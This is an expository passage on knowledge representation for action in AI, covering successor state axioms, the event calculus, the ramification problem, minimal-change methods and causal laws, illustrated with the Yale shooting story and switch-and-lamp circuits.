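| alive(S₂) ∧ ¬loaded(S₂) | alive(S₁) ∧ ¬loaded(S₁) |
| alive(S₁) ∧ ¬loaded(S₁) | alive(S₀) ∧ ¬true, which is false |

In the first row the action is a shot, so the turkey survives only if the gun is not loaded. In the second row the action is waiting. The unique-names axioms distinguish it from loading, unloading and shooting, so both fluents keep their values. In the third row the action is loading, which makes loaded true whatever came before. The formula reduces to false, so the turkey is dead in S₃. The proof does not use the fact that the turkey was alive at the start, but we would need that fact to conclude that the shot killed it.

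Hanks and McDermott's anomalous model no longer arises. The gun could become unloaded during the wait only if waiting were the same action as unloading or shooting, and the unique-names axioms rule that out.

Regression also works on Poss, which lets a program check whether an agent could carry out a plan. Soutchanski's example is a student who registers for a course and then drops it twice. The second drop requires that the student still be enrolled, and this precondition regresses to false. Fiora Pirri and Reiter proved in 1999 that regression is correct in general. The full set of axioms entails a formula about a later situation exactly when the initial facts and the unique-names axioms entail its regressed form.

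The initial facts need not be complete. If we don't know whether the gun is loaded and someone shoots without loading it first, the question of whether the turkey survives regresses to alive(S₀) ∧ ¬loaded(S₀), so we would have to find out whether the turkey was alive and the gun unloaded in the initial situation. In the 1997 debate, Reiter used incomplete knowledge to defend logical solutions of the frame problem against Patrick Hayes, who had suggested that planners not based on logic work without one. Reiter replied that STRIPS-style planners do so because they assume complete information about the state, and that a robot with complete information would not need sensors.

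Hayes also complained that the situation calculus favours prediction over explanation, whereas people can infer from a corpse that someone pulled the trigger. Successor state axioms support this kind of inference as well as prediction. If the turkey was alive before an action and dead after it, the axiom for alive entails that the action was a shot and that the gun was loaded. *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2015) describes these axioms as encoding the causal laws of the modelled world, and inferring the shot from the death does not make the death the cause of the shot. The inference also does not bring back the anomalous model, because no default supplies the false premise that the turkey survives.

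Regression still has the inferential frame problem that Thielscher describes, because it traces every fluent back through the history one action at a time. Schubert showed in 1990 that a program can often avoid this work. Given explanation closure, the "sleeping dog" strategy of STRIPS is a sound form of deduction, so a program that uses it still has a proof that the entries it leaves unchanged are correct.

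### Why the solution works only "sometimes"

The subtitle of Reiter's paper calls his method "a simple solution (sometimes)", and one of its restrictions is that every action must be deterministic. Flipping a coin has the effect heads(do(flip, s)) ∨ tails(do(flip, s)), which does not fit the derivation because no condition guarantees that a flip makes heads true. If the modeller leaves the flip out of the axiom for heads, the coin always stays as it was, and if the modeller puts it on the positive list, the coin always lands heads. Craig Boutilier and Nir Friedman later found a simple solution for nondeterministic actions, but they had to abandon some of the main intuitions behind Reiter's.

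A modeller can sometimes remove the uncertainty by naming its source. In one of Schubert's examples, a dropped object breaks if it is fragile, but nobody knows whether it is. With fragility as a condition in the axiom for broken, the model correctly leaves the outcome open. This helps less with the coin, because whatever decides the result would have to change from one flip to the next. Schubert's separate closure axioms are more flexible. His 1994 version of the turkey story includes an action called Spin, which he lists as a possible explanation for the gun becoming either loaded or unloaded. He gives no effect axiom for Spin, so the model does not imply whether the gun is loaded after a spin.

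The other restriction concerns state constraints. Some are harmless. In Soutchanski's blocks world, no two blocks can rest directly on the same block, and if this is true at the start, the successor state axioms keep it true in every situation that the robot can reach. A constraint causes trouble when it creates indirect effects. Suppose the effect axioms for the lamp circuit cover only the switches. Since none of them mentions the lamp, both of its lists are empty, and its axiom reduces to

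light(do(a, s)) ↔ light(s)

The lamp can never change, so if the second switch is closed and the lamp is off, closing the first switch leaves both switches closed and the lamp off. The wiring constraint contradicts the axiom, so adding it makes the theory inconsistent rather than turning the lamp on. In classical logic, an inconsistent theory entails every formula.

Reiter's method therefore requires the modeller to restate indirect effects as direct ones. For the lamp, this gives

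light(do(a, s)) ↔ (a = toggle1 ∧ ¬sw1(s) ∧ sw2(s)) ∨ (a = toggle2 ∧ sw1(s) ∧ ¬sw2(s)) ∨ (light(s) ∧ a ≠ toggle1 ∧ a ≠ toggle2)

The formula is correct, but its author worked out by hand what the wiring implies for each switch. Soutchanski calls it a strong assumption that someone has done this for the whole model. McIlraith (1997) automated the work in *Representing Actions and State Constraints in Model-Based Diagnosis* for constraints whose dependencies contain no cycles, such as those of a power plant where turning on a pump lets water into a header.

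Brachman and Levesque (2005) note that the basic calculus also has no durations, simultaneous actions, continuous movement or hidden events. Several of these limits can be removed. By 1997, Reiter had named concurrency, continuous time and sensing among the extensions for which his basic solution was sufficient.

### When the list leaves something out

Suppose that damp can ruin the charge while the shooter waits, but the modeller never thought of it. The effect axioms alone would leave open whether the gun is still loaded after the wait. The successor state axiom entails that it is, even if damp has ruined the charge, so the program proves the death of a turkey that actually survives. Whenever the list omits a cause, the model rules out a change that really occurs.

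Observing that the turkey is alive then contradicts the axioms. Classical logic cannot withdraw the earlier conclusion, so someone has to repair the theory. McCarthy's abnormality predicate works better in this case. If we add the premise that the turkey is alive in S₃, it follows by circumscription that the gun became unloaded during the wait. This was the anomalous model of the original story, but it is correct here.

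Schubert did not regard this as a special weakness of closure axioms. He pointed out in 1994 that effect axioms are fallible too, yet hardly anyone objects to the axiom that firing a loaded gun at Fred kills him. Schubert recommended reasoning from axioms that are "practically certain" and revising them when they fail. If a wall he painted blue turns green as it dries, he will correct his effect axioms. But if a prankster hiding in the closet repaints it red, the axioms were right and his record of what happened was wrong. In Reiter's calculus, a history can include such actions by others. In his example, Fido eats the sandwich that the robot was supposed to fetch, but the model can predict the loss only in histories that contain Fido's action.

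Schubert objected to assuming completeness everywhere. In his example, a robot that goes to an object x ends up next to x, but it may also end up next to other things near x, depending on details of its path that the model leaves out. The completeness assumption excludes this possibility, because under it the robot comes to be next to an object only by going to that object. Schubert therefore kept the effect axioms and the closure axioms separate, and wrote a weaker closure axiom for this case, under which the robot comes to be next to an object only if it goes to that object or to something near it. A program can still infer from this axiom that the robot has not come to be next to anything on the far side of the room. But it cannot infer from Schubert's pair of axioms whether the robot ends up next to a vase near x, whereas Reiter's biconditional would let it prove that the robot does not.

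## How does the event calculus rule out unexplained change?

The event calculus uses two lists, one of the events that occur and one of the effects that events have, and assumes that both are complete. A fluent can therefore change only if a listed event has a listed effect that changes it. Reiter's successor state axioms also assume a complete list of causes, but the event calculus places events on a single timeline, so it must also assume that no unlisted events occur.

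### From database updates to a logic of events

The first version of the event calculus was a logic program, which Kowalski and Sergot presented in *A Logic-based Calculus of Events* (1986). They wanted to update databases and interpret stories, where news of an event often arrives late. In their example, Mary becomes a lecturer on 10 May 1970 and leaves as a professor on 1 October 1980. The database's user records both events before learning that she was promoted on 1 June 1975. The user then adds the promotion without deleting anything, and the program infers that her lectureship ended with the promotion and that her professorship lasted until she left.

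The second inference relies on a default. The promotion starts a period as professor and the departure ends one, and the program treats these as the same period unless it can show that something came between them. It uses negation as failure, which counts "not p" as true when every attempt to prove p fails. If the user later records that Mary left in January 1978 and returned in October 1979, the program withdraws its conclusion.

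Kowalski and Sergot show how negation as failure, a closed-world assumption, can lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose the database records that Jack became a professor, became a professor again and then left. An unreported event must have ended his first professorship, but their rules could find an ending only among reported events. The program would conclude that his first professorship lasted until he left.

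Kowalski and Sergot developed the event calculus largely to avoid carrying every fact from one situation to the next, which they called "so computationally inefficient as to be intolerable". A program can instead find the event that made a fact true and check whether a later event ended it.

Their original rules also reasoned backwards, from Mary's departure to the period before it. Later versions dropped this backward reasoning. *The Situation Calculus and Event Calculus Compared* (Kowalski and Sadri, 1994) describes a simplified calculus with a single central axiom. During the 1990s, Murray Shanahan and others rebuilt the calculus in classical logic, replacing negation as failure with circumscription.

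### The central axiom

Shanahan, in *The Event Calculus Explained*, uses these predicates:

| Predicate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Happens(a, t) | event a occurs at time t |
| Initiates(a, f, t) | if a occurs at t, fluent f is true afterwards |
| Terminates(a, f, t) | if a occurs at t, fluent f is false afterwards |
| HoldsAt(f, t) | fluent f is true at time t |
| Clipped(t₁, f, t₂) | an event between t₁ and t₂ terminates f |

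The central axiom is that a fluent holds if an earlier event initiated it and no event in between terminated it:

Happens(a, t₁) ∧ Initiates(a, f, t₁) ∧ t₁ < t₂ ∧ ¬Clipped(t₁, f, t₂) → HoldsAt(f, t₂)

A second axiom defines Clipped:

Clipped(t₁, f, t₂) ↔ ∃a, t [Happens(a, t) ∧ t₁ < t < t₂ ∧ Terminates(a, f, t)]

A third axiom covers fluents that are true from the start. If InitiallyP(f) is true and nothing has clipped f since time 0, f still holds.

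Because the inequalities are strict, a fluent becomes true only after the event that initiates it and is still true at the moment of the event that terminates it. Loading a gun at time 1 makes it loaded at every moment after 1, but not at 1 itself.

### The shooting story on a timeline

Shanahan replaces the wait in the Yale shooting story with a sneeze. Someone loads the gun at time 1, sneezes at 2 and shoots at 3, and the question is whether the victim is dead at 4. The effects are

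Initiates(load, loaded, t)

HoldsAt(loaded, t) → Initiates(shoot, dead, t)

HoldsAt(loaded, t) → Terminates(shoot, alive, t)

and the narrative is

InitiallyP(alive), Happens(load, 1), Happens(sneeze, 2), Happens(shoot, 3)

These formulas and the axioms do not yet entail that the victim dies. In some models the sneeze unloads the gun, and in others an unreported event does. Excluding these models requires two closures and unique-names axioms like those of the situation calculus.

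One closure is that events have no effects except those stated. It turns the effect formulas into definitions. Initiates then covers only two cases: loading makes loaded true, and shooting makes dead true if the gun is loaded at the time. Terminates covers only one:

Terminates(a, f, t) ↔ HoldsAt(loaded, t) ∧ a = shoot ∧ f = alive

The other is that no events occur except those the narrative gives or the model's rules derive:

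Happens(a, t) ↔ (a = load ∧ t = 1) ∨ (a = sneeze ∧ t = 2) ∨ (a = shoot ∧ t = 3)

To prove that the gun is loaded at 3, we start from the loading at 1 and show that no event between 1 and 3 terminates *loaded*. The only event in that interval is the sneeze, which terminates nothing. The shot therefore makes *dead* true, and no later event terminates *dead*.

| Time | Event | Provably true at that time | Effect of the event |
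|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | alive | |
| 1 | load | alive | initiates loaded |
| 2 | sneeze | alive, loaded | none |
| 3 | shoot | alive, loaded | initiates dead, terminates alive |
| 4 | | dead, loaded | |

The story needs a separate fluent for death because these axioms state only when a fluent is true. They let us prove that "dead" is true at time 4, but not that "alive" is false. Shanahan's full calculus adds corresponding axioms for when a fluent is false, so a terminated fluent stays false until an event initiates it again.

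### Why events and effects need separate minimisation

An author could write the three definitions by hand, but circumscription produces them from the simpler formulas. Let Σ stand for the effect formulas, Δ for the narrative, SC for the three axioms and Ω for the unique-names axioms. CIRC[Σ; P] is the circumscription of Σ that minimises P. Shanahan's theory is then

CIRC[Σ; Initiates, Terminates] ∧ CIRC[Δ; Happens] ∧ SC ∧ Ω

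The persistence axioms, SC, are kept outside both circumscriptions because the anomaly would return if we put everything into one, minimised all three predicates together and let HoldsAt vary. A model in which the sneeze unloads the gun would have an extra effect, Terminates(sneeze, loaded, 2). But since the gun is not loaded after 2, Terminates(shoot, alive, t) need not hold for any later t. The model gains one termination and loses others, so it is neither larger nor smaller than the intended model, and minimisation does not rule it out. If the model also includes an action that unloads the gun, an unreported unloading at 2.5 has the same result, because the extra event makes Happens larger and Terminates smaller.

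Minimising effects and events separately prevents both exchanges. When we minimise the effects, we use only Σ and hold HoldsAt fixed. Whenever the gun is loaded, Σ never requires a sneeze to terminate anything, so the smallest Terminates relation does not include the sneeze. When we minimise the events, we use only Δ, which does not require an unloading. The persistence axioms then apply to events and effects that are already settled. Unlike Baker's method, which also holds the facts fixed, this method needs no axiom about which situations exist.

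In most of Shanahan's examples, the two circumscriptions amount to changing "if" to "if and only if", and he likens the result to Reiter's solution. The minimisation matters when we add information. If we learn that someone unloaded the gun at 2.5, we add that event to Δ and the effect of unloading to Σ. We can then no longer prove that the victim dies, although we have deleted nothing.

### Switching inertia off

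Some actions leave a fluent's value open. In one variation of the story, the shooter spins the gun's cylinder instead of sneezing, as in Russian roulette. The full calculus handles this with Releases(a, f, t), which means that inertia no longer applies to f after a. The definition of Clipped changes to include it:

Clipped(t₁, f, t₂) ↔ ∃a, t [Happens(a, t) ∧ t₁ < t < t₂ ∧ (Terminates(a, f, t) ∨ Releases(a, f, t))]

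A false fluent no longer has to stay false after it is released, either. After the spin, the axioms entail neither "loaded" nor "not loaded", so the victim is alive at time 4 in some models and not in others.

Shanahan points out a flaw in this version. Since nothing constrains the released fluent, there are models in which the gun becomes loaded and unloaded many times between the spin and the shot. His remedy is a determining fluent, which inertia never governs and which only settles the outcome of an event. For a coin, he writes

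HoldsAt(itsHeads, t) → Initiates(toss, heads, t)

¬HoldsAt(itsHeads, t) → Terminates(toss, heads, t)

The determining fluent itsHeads may vary freely, but it affects the coin only at the moment of a toss. The fluent heads is subject to inertia, so the coin keeps the same face up until someone tosses it again. The determining fluent provides a hidden cause that can differ from one toss to the next, which Reiter's axioms lacked for coin tosses.

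Reiter proposed a harder case, in which someone throws a coin onto a chessboard and it lands on a white square, a black square or both. Methods that minimise change tend to exclude "both", because touching two squares is a bigger change than touching one. The event calculus allows all three outcomes by using one determining fluent for each colour and a constraint that at least one of these fluents is true.

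### Simultaneous events, triggered events and continuous change

The calculus can represent simultaneous actions because two events can happen at the same time, but their effects may interact. Lifting one side of a full soup bowl spills the soup, whereas lifting both sides together raises the bowl from the table without a spill. Shanahan adds a predicate, Cancels, to specify that each lift cancels the other's effect on the fluent spilled. Shanahan also adds a combined event, liftLeft & liftRight, which terminates the fluent onTable. The axiom that derives this event from its two parts must be inside the circumscription of Happens, because otherwise it would contradict the closed list of events.

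Events can also follow from the state of the world. Water runs into a vessel whose rim is at level 10, and an overflow occurs when the water reaches the rim:

HoldsAt(level(10), t) ∧ HoldsAt(filling, t) → Happens(overflow, t)

Because this rule belongs to the narrative part, Δ, minimising Happens allows an overflow exactly when the rule's condition is true. Shanahan also uses triggered events to model indirect effects in electrical circuits.

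Shanahan models the rising water with a predicate, Trajectory, which gives the value of a changing quantity as a function of the time since the change began. Here the level rises by one unit per unit of time while filling is true. If the vessel is empty and someone turns on the tap at 5, the level is 10 at 15. Turning on the tap must release the level from inertia, which would otherwise require it to stay at 0. At 15 the overflow terminates filling, initiates spilling and fixes the level at 10. A fluent is still true at the moment of the event that ends it, so filling is true at 15, as the overflow rule requires, and false afterwards, which means the overflow happens only once.

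### One timeline or many futures

Reiter's situations form a tree of possible histories, whereas a narrative in the event calculus describes a single course of events. Despite this difference, Kowalski and Sadri wrote both calculi as logic programs with a shared vocabulary and proved that the event calculus implies the situation calculus when no two events coincide. In this case, the converse also holds if one adds an axiom of induction over situations.

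The situation calculus and the event calculus still suit different questions. Kowalski and Sadri give the example of a counterfactual, which asks how things would have turned out if a different event had happened. Some versions of the situation calculus answer this fairly easily, because their tree of possible histories already includes both the actual history and the imagined one. The event calculus uses a single timeline, so someone would have to remove the actual event before adding the imagined one.

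Planning also differs between the two formalisms. In the situation calculus, a program can plan by deduction. It proves that some sequence of actions leads to a situation where the goal is true, and the proof contains the sequence. In the event calculus, the program plans by abduction. It looks for Happens facts, and an order for them, that entail the goal when added to the narrative. Kave Eshghi first showed how to plan this way. If the goal is a loaded gun at time 4, the program can assume that someone loads it at 3, then check that nothing clips loaded before 4. Whenever the program assumes an event, it also has to check the event's preconditions. For example, it may assume that a person gives away an object only if that person has it.

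Abduction works equally well for explanation. If the victim turns out to be alive at time 4, the closed theory of the shooting story is false. A program that may assume further events can explain the survival by assuming that someone unloaded the gun before the shot, but only if the model includes an event that unloads the gun.

### Programs that run the event calculus

Shanahan wrote an early planner in Prolog. He and Mark Witkowski later translated the calculus into propositional logic for general-purpose solvers, as Erik Mueller did separately. Mueller's program was faster, but it could not handle recursive axioms or axioms with alternatives. Lee and Palla (2014), in *Reformulating the Situation Calculus and the Event Calculus*, removed these limits for finite domains by using answer set programming. In this kind of logic programming, a solver searches for sets of facts in which the program's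 rules justify every fact. Circumscription and answer sets can give different results, but Lee and Palla proved that the results agree for a class of formulas that includes the event calculus. In their experiments, their method was significantly faster than Mueller's program.

Most answer set solvers first replace every variable with each of its possible values, including every moment of time, so time must be discrete and the program grows with the length of the timeline. *Modeling and Reasoning in Event Calculus using Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (2021) describes s(CASP), a system that instead works backwards from a query and treats time as continuous. s(CASP) can also print the proof behind each answer. *Early Validation of High-level System Requirements with Event Calculus* (2024) applies s(CASP) to the specification of a pump that patients use to give themselves painkillers.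 The analysis found several inconsistencies and a violation of a safety property.

In continuous time, reasoning with the event calculus may never finish. Vašíček, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *On Zeno-like Behaviors in the Event Calculus with Goal-directed Answer Set Programming*, model a bank that charges a single fee when a balance falls below 1,000. A withdrawal at time 20 leaves 500. Under the central axiom, the new balance holds at every moment after 20 but not at 20, so there is no first moment at which the fee is due. To test whether the bank has already charged the fee, s(CASP) checks earlier and earlier moments and never finishes. The modeller can avoid this by charging the fee after a tiny fixed delay, or at the same moment as the withdrawal.

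s(CASP) also loops on the vessel of water, even though the overflow has a definite time. The model is sound, but the overflow event sets the level to 10, so the search keeps trying an earlier overflow as a possible reason for the level being 10. Vašíček and colleagues restrict the rule so that the level must come from the filling, and they have added an option to s(CASP) that detects such chains and stops with a warning.

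Vašíček, Arias and colleagues (2026), much the same group, tried another approach later that year in *Event Calculus Meets Hybrid ASP*. They number only the steps at which events occur and leave the time of each step to a solver for linear equations. This avoids a false prediction that whole-number time can cause. With whole-number times, an object dropped at time 10 from a height of 21, falling 2 units per unit of time, is at height 1 at time 20 and −1 at time 21, so a rule that triggers the impact at height 0 never applies and the object falls through the floor. With fractional times, the impact occurs at 20.5. A further constraint prevents the solver from skipping over height 0 between two steps.

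They encoded more than 30 problems in this way, including the Yale story and the stolen car. Enlarging the range of times and values did not slow the hybrid programs, which used at most 30 megabytes of memory in that test. An ordinary answer set solver used up to 50 gigabytes on the problems where it ran out of time. The method handles only quantities that change at a constant rate between events. It also tries one number of steps after another, up to a maximum the user sets, and cannot yet prove that no number would work. If it finds no sequence of events that leads to an accident, a longer sequence might still lead to one.

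## Why do rules about possible states not settle indirect effects?

A state constraint rules out impossible states, but it does not determine which fluent must change when an action would lead to such a state. Two methods from the late 1980s try to derive indirect effects from constraints by assuming that as little as possible changes. Neither can reliably predict that closing a switch turns on the lamp.

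### Two equally small changes

The first switch is open, the second is closed and the lamp is off. Closing the first switch makes sw1 true and leaves four combinations of the other two fluents.

| Second switch | Lamp | Allowed by sw1 ∧ sw2 ≡ light? | Fluents that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed | on | yes | sw1, light |
| closed | off | no | sw1 |
| open | on | no | sw1, sw2, light |
| open | off | yes | sw1, sw2 |

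The wiring allows both the first and last rows. As with Baker's method, set inclusion can't rank them, and counting changes doesn't help because each row involves two.

Winslett (1988), in *Reasoning About Action Using a Possible Models Approach*, gives an exact definition of the smallest change. She calls each state that the world might be in a model, and marks some formulas, such as state constraints, as protected, which means that they must remain true after every action. Let Diff(M, N) be the set of fluents whose values differ between states M and N. If an action with direct effects E takes place in M, then N is a possible result when

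1. E and all the protected formulas are true in N, and
2. no other state N′ that meets condition 1 has Diff(M, N′) ⊊ Diff(M, N)

where ⊊ means "is a proper subset of". If the starting state is uncertain, the program applies the test to every state that might be the actual one and pools the results.

In the circuit, condition 1 leaves the first and last rows of the table, and condition 2 removes neither. The possible models approach therefore predicts that the lamp comes on or the second switch opens. That prediction is true but too weak for a robot that needs light to prove that closing the switch will provide it.

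The method does give the right answer when someone opens a switch. Suppose both switches are closed and the lamp is on. Once the first switch is open, the wiring requires the lamp to be off. The second switch could open as well, but that would be one more change, so condition 2 excludes it.

### Changing the description instead of the world

Winslett meant her method to replace the possible worlds approach, which *Reasoning about action. I* (1988) had proposed for domains too rich for anyone to anticipate every situation. The older method works on a description, a set D of formulas, and removes as few of them as it can. Ginsberg and Smith, in *Reasoning About Action II*, define a possible world for an action with direct effects C as a set T of formulas taken from D ∪ C, where

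- T contains all of C and every protected formula in D,
- T is consistent, and
- no larger set meets the first two conditions.

The result of the action is the set of formulas that all the possible worlds share.

For the circuit, D contains ¬sw1, sw2, ¬light and the protected wiring constraint, and C contains sw1. The program has to drop ¬sw1. It can't keep both sw2 and ¬light, since together with sw1 they violate the wiring constraint. One possible world keeps sw2, which implies that the lamp is on, and the other keeps ¬light, which implies that the second switch is open. The two worlds share only sw1 and the wiring constraint, so the method allows the same two outcomes as Winslett's.

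Its answer also depends on which facts the author of the description leaves out. The author might omit ¬light, because it follows from ¬sw1 and the wiring. There is then only one possible world, the one with sw2, and the lamp comes on as it should. But the author could just as reasonably omit a fact that the program will need later. When both switches are closed and the lamp is on, for example, sw2 follows from light, so the author might leave it out. If someone then opens the first switch, the program has to drop light and can no longer infer the position of the second switch.

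Winslett's own example is set in a living room with two ventilation ducts in the floor. A television stands on one duct and a birdcage on the other, while a magazine and a newspaper lie on the floor. The description includes the magazine's position, but the newspaper's position has to be inferred. If a robot moves the television to the floor, then according to the possible worlds approach, the newspaper may have flown onto the empty duct, but the magazine can't have.

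Winslett's method treats the two alike because it compares states and ignores the wording of the description. It allows either of them, or the birdcage, to fly onto the duct, which makes six possible results in all. Under her constraints, an object on a duct blocks it, and the room is stuffy exactly when both ducts are blocked. If the newspaper lands on the empty duct, the duct is still blocked and the room is still stuffy, so one strange movement prevents two ordinary changes. The anomalous model of the Yale shooting story arose from the same kind of exchange.

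### One formula, two mechanisms

One might hope that a cleverer measure of change would choose correctly between the lamp and the switch. The ventilated room shows why no measure based only on the constraint can do so. In Ginsberg and Smith's version, a plant stands on one duct and someone puts the television on the other. The constraint is

blocked(duct1) ∧ blocked(duct2) ≡ stuffy

and again there are two outcomes. Either the room becomes stuffy, or the air pushes the plant off its duct and the room stays fresh. Ginsberg and Smith accept both, because nobody has specified how heavy the plant is, and Winslett finds both reasonable in her own version, which has a newspaper in place of the plant.

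This constraint has the same form as the wiring constraint, with the ducts in place of the switches and the stuffy room in place of the lit lamp. We know from how air and switches behave that a displaced plant is plausible and a switch that springs open is not. A method that uses only the form of the constraint must either allow both or exclude both.

A circuit that Lifschitz introduced in 1990 is more symmetrical still. The lamp is on exactly when the two switches are in the same position, as on a staircase with a switch at each end:

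light ≡ (up1 ≡ up2)

The constraint light ≡ (up1 ≡ up2) is logically equivalent to up2 ≡ (up1 ≡ light), so its form does not show which fluent is the lamp. Every flip of a switch has two minimal outcomes, including the flips that turn the lamp off. Thielscher remarks in *Computing Ramifications by Postprocessing* that no syntactic criterion can decide between them.

### Sorting the fluents

A natural repair is to specify which fluents are more likely to change. The modeller sorts them into primary fluents, which persist unless something forces them to change, and dependent fluents, which follow the primary ones. The program then compares two states by their primary fluents first, and the state in which fewer of these change (by set inclusion) is closer to the old one. The program compares the dependent fluents only if the primary changes are the same.

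Treating the switches as primary fluents and the lamp as a dependent one gives the right result for the circuit. If the lamp comes on, sw1 is the only primary fluent that changes, whereas both switches change if the second one springs open. Lifschitz used this division for his own circuit, calling the two kinds "frame" and "non-frame" fluents, and he and Kartha developed it in 1994. According to *Embracing Occlusion in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, Doherty and Peppas then added it to PMON, a logic of action that previously could not handle indirect effects.

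Winslett had already suggested a similar ordering for the living room. If the program minimises changes of location before changes in blockage and stuffiness, nothing moves onto the empty duct when the robot removes the television. But the same ordering also keeps the plant in place when someone puts the television on the free duct, so the program derives that the room must become stuffy. Someone who thinks the air might push a light plant away can't express that by ranking these fluents.

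### A switch that is both cause and effect

Thielscher argues that some fluents don't belong in either category. He adds a third switch and a relay, an electromagnet that can pull the second switch open. The first switch now has two positions. When it is up (sw1 is true) it connects the lamp, and when it is down it connects the relay. The constraints are

sw1 ∧ sw2 ≡ light

¬sw1 ∧ sw3 ≡ relay

relay → ¬sw2

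At the start the first switch is down, the second is closed and the third is open, and neither the relay nor the lamp is on. Someone closes the third switch. In the real circuit this activates the relay, which opens the second switch. The constraints allow three outcomes, and the third switch changes in all of them.

| Outcome | Other primary fluents that change | Dependent fluents that change |
|---|---|---|
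| The relay activates and the second switch opens | sw2 | relay |
| The first switch jumps up and the lamp comes on | sw1 | light |
| The first switch jumps up and the second switch opens | sw1, sw2 | none |

Sorting excludes the last outcome because that outcome's primary changes include those of each of the others. It leaves both of the first two possible, so a program that uses sorting must allow for the possibility that closing one switch makes another jump up and light the lamp.

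Making sw2 a dependent fluent fixes this case but breaks another. If someone instead flips the first switch up in the same starting state, the lamp should come on. But with sw2 and light both dependent, the program again allows either the lamp to come on or the second switch to open. Thielscher's definition lets the modeller categorize fluents differently in each state, but that doesn't help, because the two actions start from the same state and need sw2 in different categories.

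Thielscher considers whether adding a third category would solve the problem. If sw1 is primary, sw2 and relay are secondary and light is tertiary, closing the third switch has only the correct outcome. He objects that this puts similar components, the switches, in different categories, and that the modeller has to analyse the possible direct and indirect effects in the circuit to find the right ranking. Larger domains might need many more categories. The ranking works in this example only because it follows the order in which the parts of the circuit affect one another, which the modeller must already know.

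In Thielscher's alternative, the modeller lists, as ordered pairs, which fluents can directly influence which others. This circuit has five such pairs. The second switch can directly influence the light (sw2, light) and be directly influenced by the relay (relay, sw2). These pairs do not conflict, because a fluent is a cause only in relation to a particular effect, whereas a category applies to the fluent on its own.

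### The turkey that must stay dead

In all these examples the right outcome was at least among the candidates. Baker's extension of the shooting story to include a walking turkey leads to a worse failure. Its constraint is that whatever walks is alive:

walking → alive

If someone shoots a turkey that is walking, the direct effect is ¬alive. In the only state compatible with this effect and the constraint, the turkey is neither alive nor walking. Minimal change therefore correctly predicts that the turkey stops walking, and the description of the shot doesn't need to include this effect.

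McCain and Turner, in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, reverse the example. The turkey is dead, and someone performs an action whose direct effect is that it walks. Thielscher describes this action as enticing the turkey to walk. Again, only one state is compatible with the effect and the constraint: the turkey is walking and alive. Winslett's definition accepts this state, so under that definition the enticement brings the turkey back to life. The possible worlds approach has the same result, because the program drops ¬alive from the description so that it can add walking without violating the constraint.

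Sorting the fluents into any number of categories can't prevent this, because a ranking only selects among the states that satisfy the constraint. Here only one state does, and it is wrong. Nobody can make a dead turkey walk, so the constraint should forbid the action instead of adding an effect to it.

### What the constraint leaves out

Every formula of the form A → B is logically equivalent to its contrapositive, ¬B → ¬A. For the turkey, the contrapositive is

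¬alive → ¬walking

The two formulas are true in exactly the same states, so a method that uses constraints only to rule out states has to treat them alike. Yet they suggest different causal claims. Being dead causes a turkey not to walk, but walking doesn't cause it to be alive. McCain and Turner call the causal relation "noncontrapositive".

The wiring constraint contains a similar pair. It entails both

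sw1 ∧ sw2 → light

sw1 ∧ ¬light → ¬sw2

which are equivalent to each other. The first matches the way the circuit works. Thielscher points out that the second is nevertheless true in every possible state and useful as evidence, since anyone who sees the first switch closed and the lamp dark can conclude that the second switch is open. The mistake is to treat this conclusion as an effect, as if the dark lamp had opened the switch. A program may need to reason both ways. In Eppe (2014), in *Tractable Epistemic Reasoning with Functional Fluents, Static Causal Laws and Postdiction*, a smart home has to predict that a person sitting in a robotic wheelchair will move when it does, and also to infer from the person's change of location that they are sitting in it.

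The constraints, then, lack direction. *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions* reaches a similar conclusion for the situation calculus, arguing that constraints which refer only to the truth values of fluents are too weak to specify indirect effects and that the modeller has to state causation explicitly.

Minimal change may still be needed. Peppas, Pagnucco and colleagues (1999), in *Preferential Semantics for Causal Systems*, hold that a concise solution to the frame and ramification problems needs both minimal change and causality. Pagnucco and Peppas, in *Causality and Minimal Change Demystified*, also complain that researchers had tested the claimed advantages of explicit causality only on representative examples. The turkey example is enough to refute any method that accepts the closest state satisfying the constraint and the direct effect, whatever its measure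 of closeness. But it can't show whether causal laws give the right answer in every other domain.

McCain and Turner add the direction that the constraint lacks by replacing it with a causal rule from ¬alive to ¬walking. They accept a new state only if it passes a fixpoint test, which requires inertia, the direct effect or a causal rule to account for every fluent's value. Under this test, shooting a turkey still stops it walking, but no state passes when someone tries to make a dead turkey walk.

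## How do causal laws select an action's indirect effects?

The fixpoint test of McCain and Turner rejects any outcome with an unexplained change. They write a causal law as a one-way inference rule, φ ⇒ ψ, which lets a program that has derived φ add ψ. The double arrow distinguishes the rule from the implication φ → ψ.

### Checking a proposed next state

Call a fluent or its negation a literal, so that a state is a set of literals, one for each fluent. Let S be the state before the action, E the action's direct effects and C the set of causal laws. A state S′ is a possible next state exactly when

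S′ = { L : L is a literal derivable from (S ∩ S′) ∪ E using the laws in C }

The intersection S ∩ S′ contains the literals that both states share, which are the facts that inertia preserves. Derivations may use ordinary propositional logic as well as the causal laws. Because S′ appears on both sides of the equation, one has to propose a next state and then check that it contains exactly the derivable literals. A state that passes is a fixpoint.

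The lamp circuit needs two laws:

sw1 ∧ sw2 ⇒ light

¬sw1 ∨ ¬sw2 ⇒ ¬light

Someone closes the first switch when the second is closed and the lamp is off, so S is {¬sw1, sw2, ¬light} and E is {sw1}.

| Proposed next state | Shared with S | Derivable literals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| sw1, sw2, light | sw2 | sw1, sw2, light | passes |
| sw1, ¬sw2, ¬light | ¬light | sw1, ¬light | fails |
| sw1, sw2, ¬light | sw2, ¬light | all of them, because light contradicts ¬light | fails |
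| sw1, ¬sw2, light | none | sw1 | fails |

Only the state with the lamp on passes. In the second row, inertia accounts for the dark lamp, but nothing lets us derive that the second switch opens. If the wiring constraint were a premise instead of a pair of rules, sw1 and ¬light would entail ¬sw2, and the second row would pass too. McCain and Turner proved that the test with constraints as premises always gives the same results as Winslett's definition of minimal change. The two methods therefore differ only in whether a program may use its background knowledge in both directions.

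McCain and Turner also proved that replacing an implication φ → ψ with the law φ ⇒ ψ can remove outcomes but never add any. Their causal test thus still requires minimal change, and also requires that every change have a cause.

The drawback of using rules is that the modeler has to write more of them. Suppose the model contains only the first law, and someone opens the first switch while the lamp is on. The state {¬sw1, sw2, light} then counts as a possible result, because the lamp's old value persists and no law implies that the lamp goes off.

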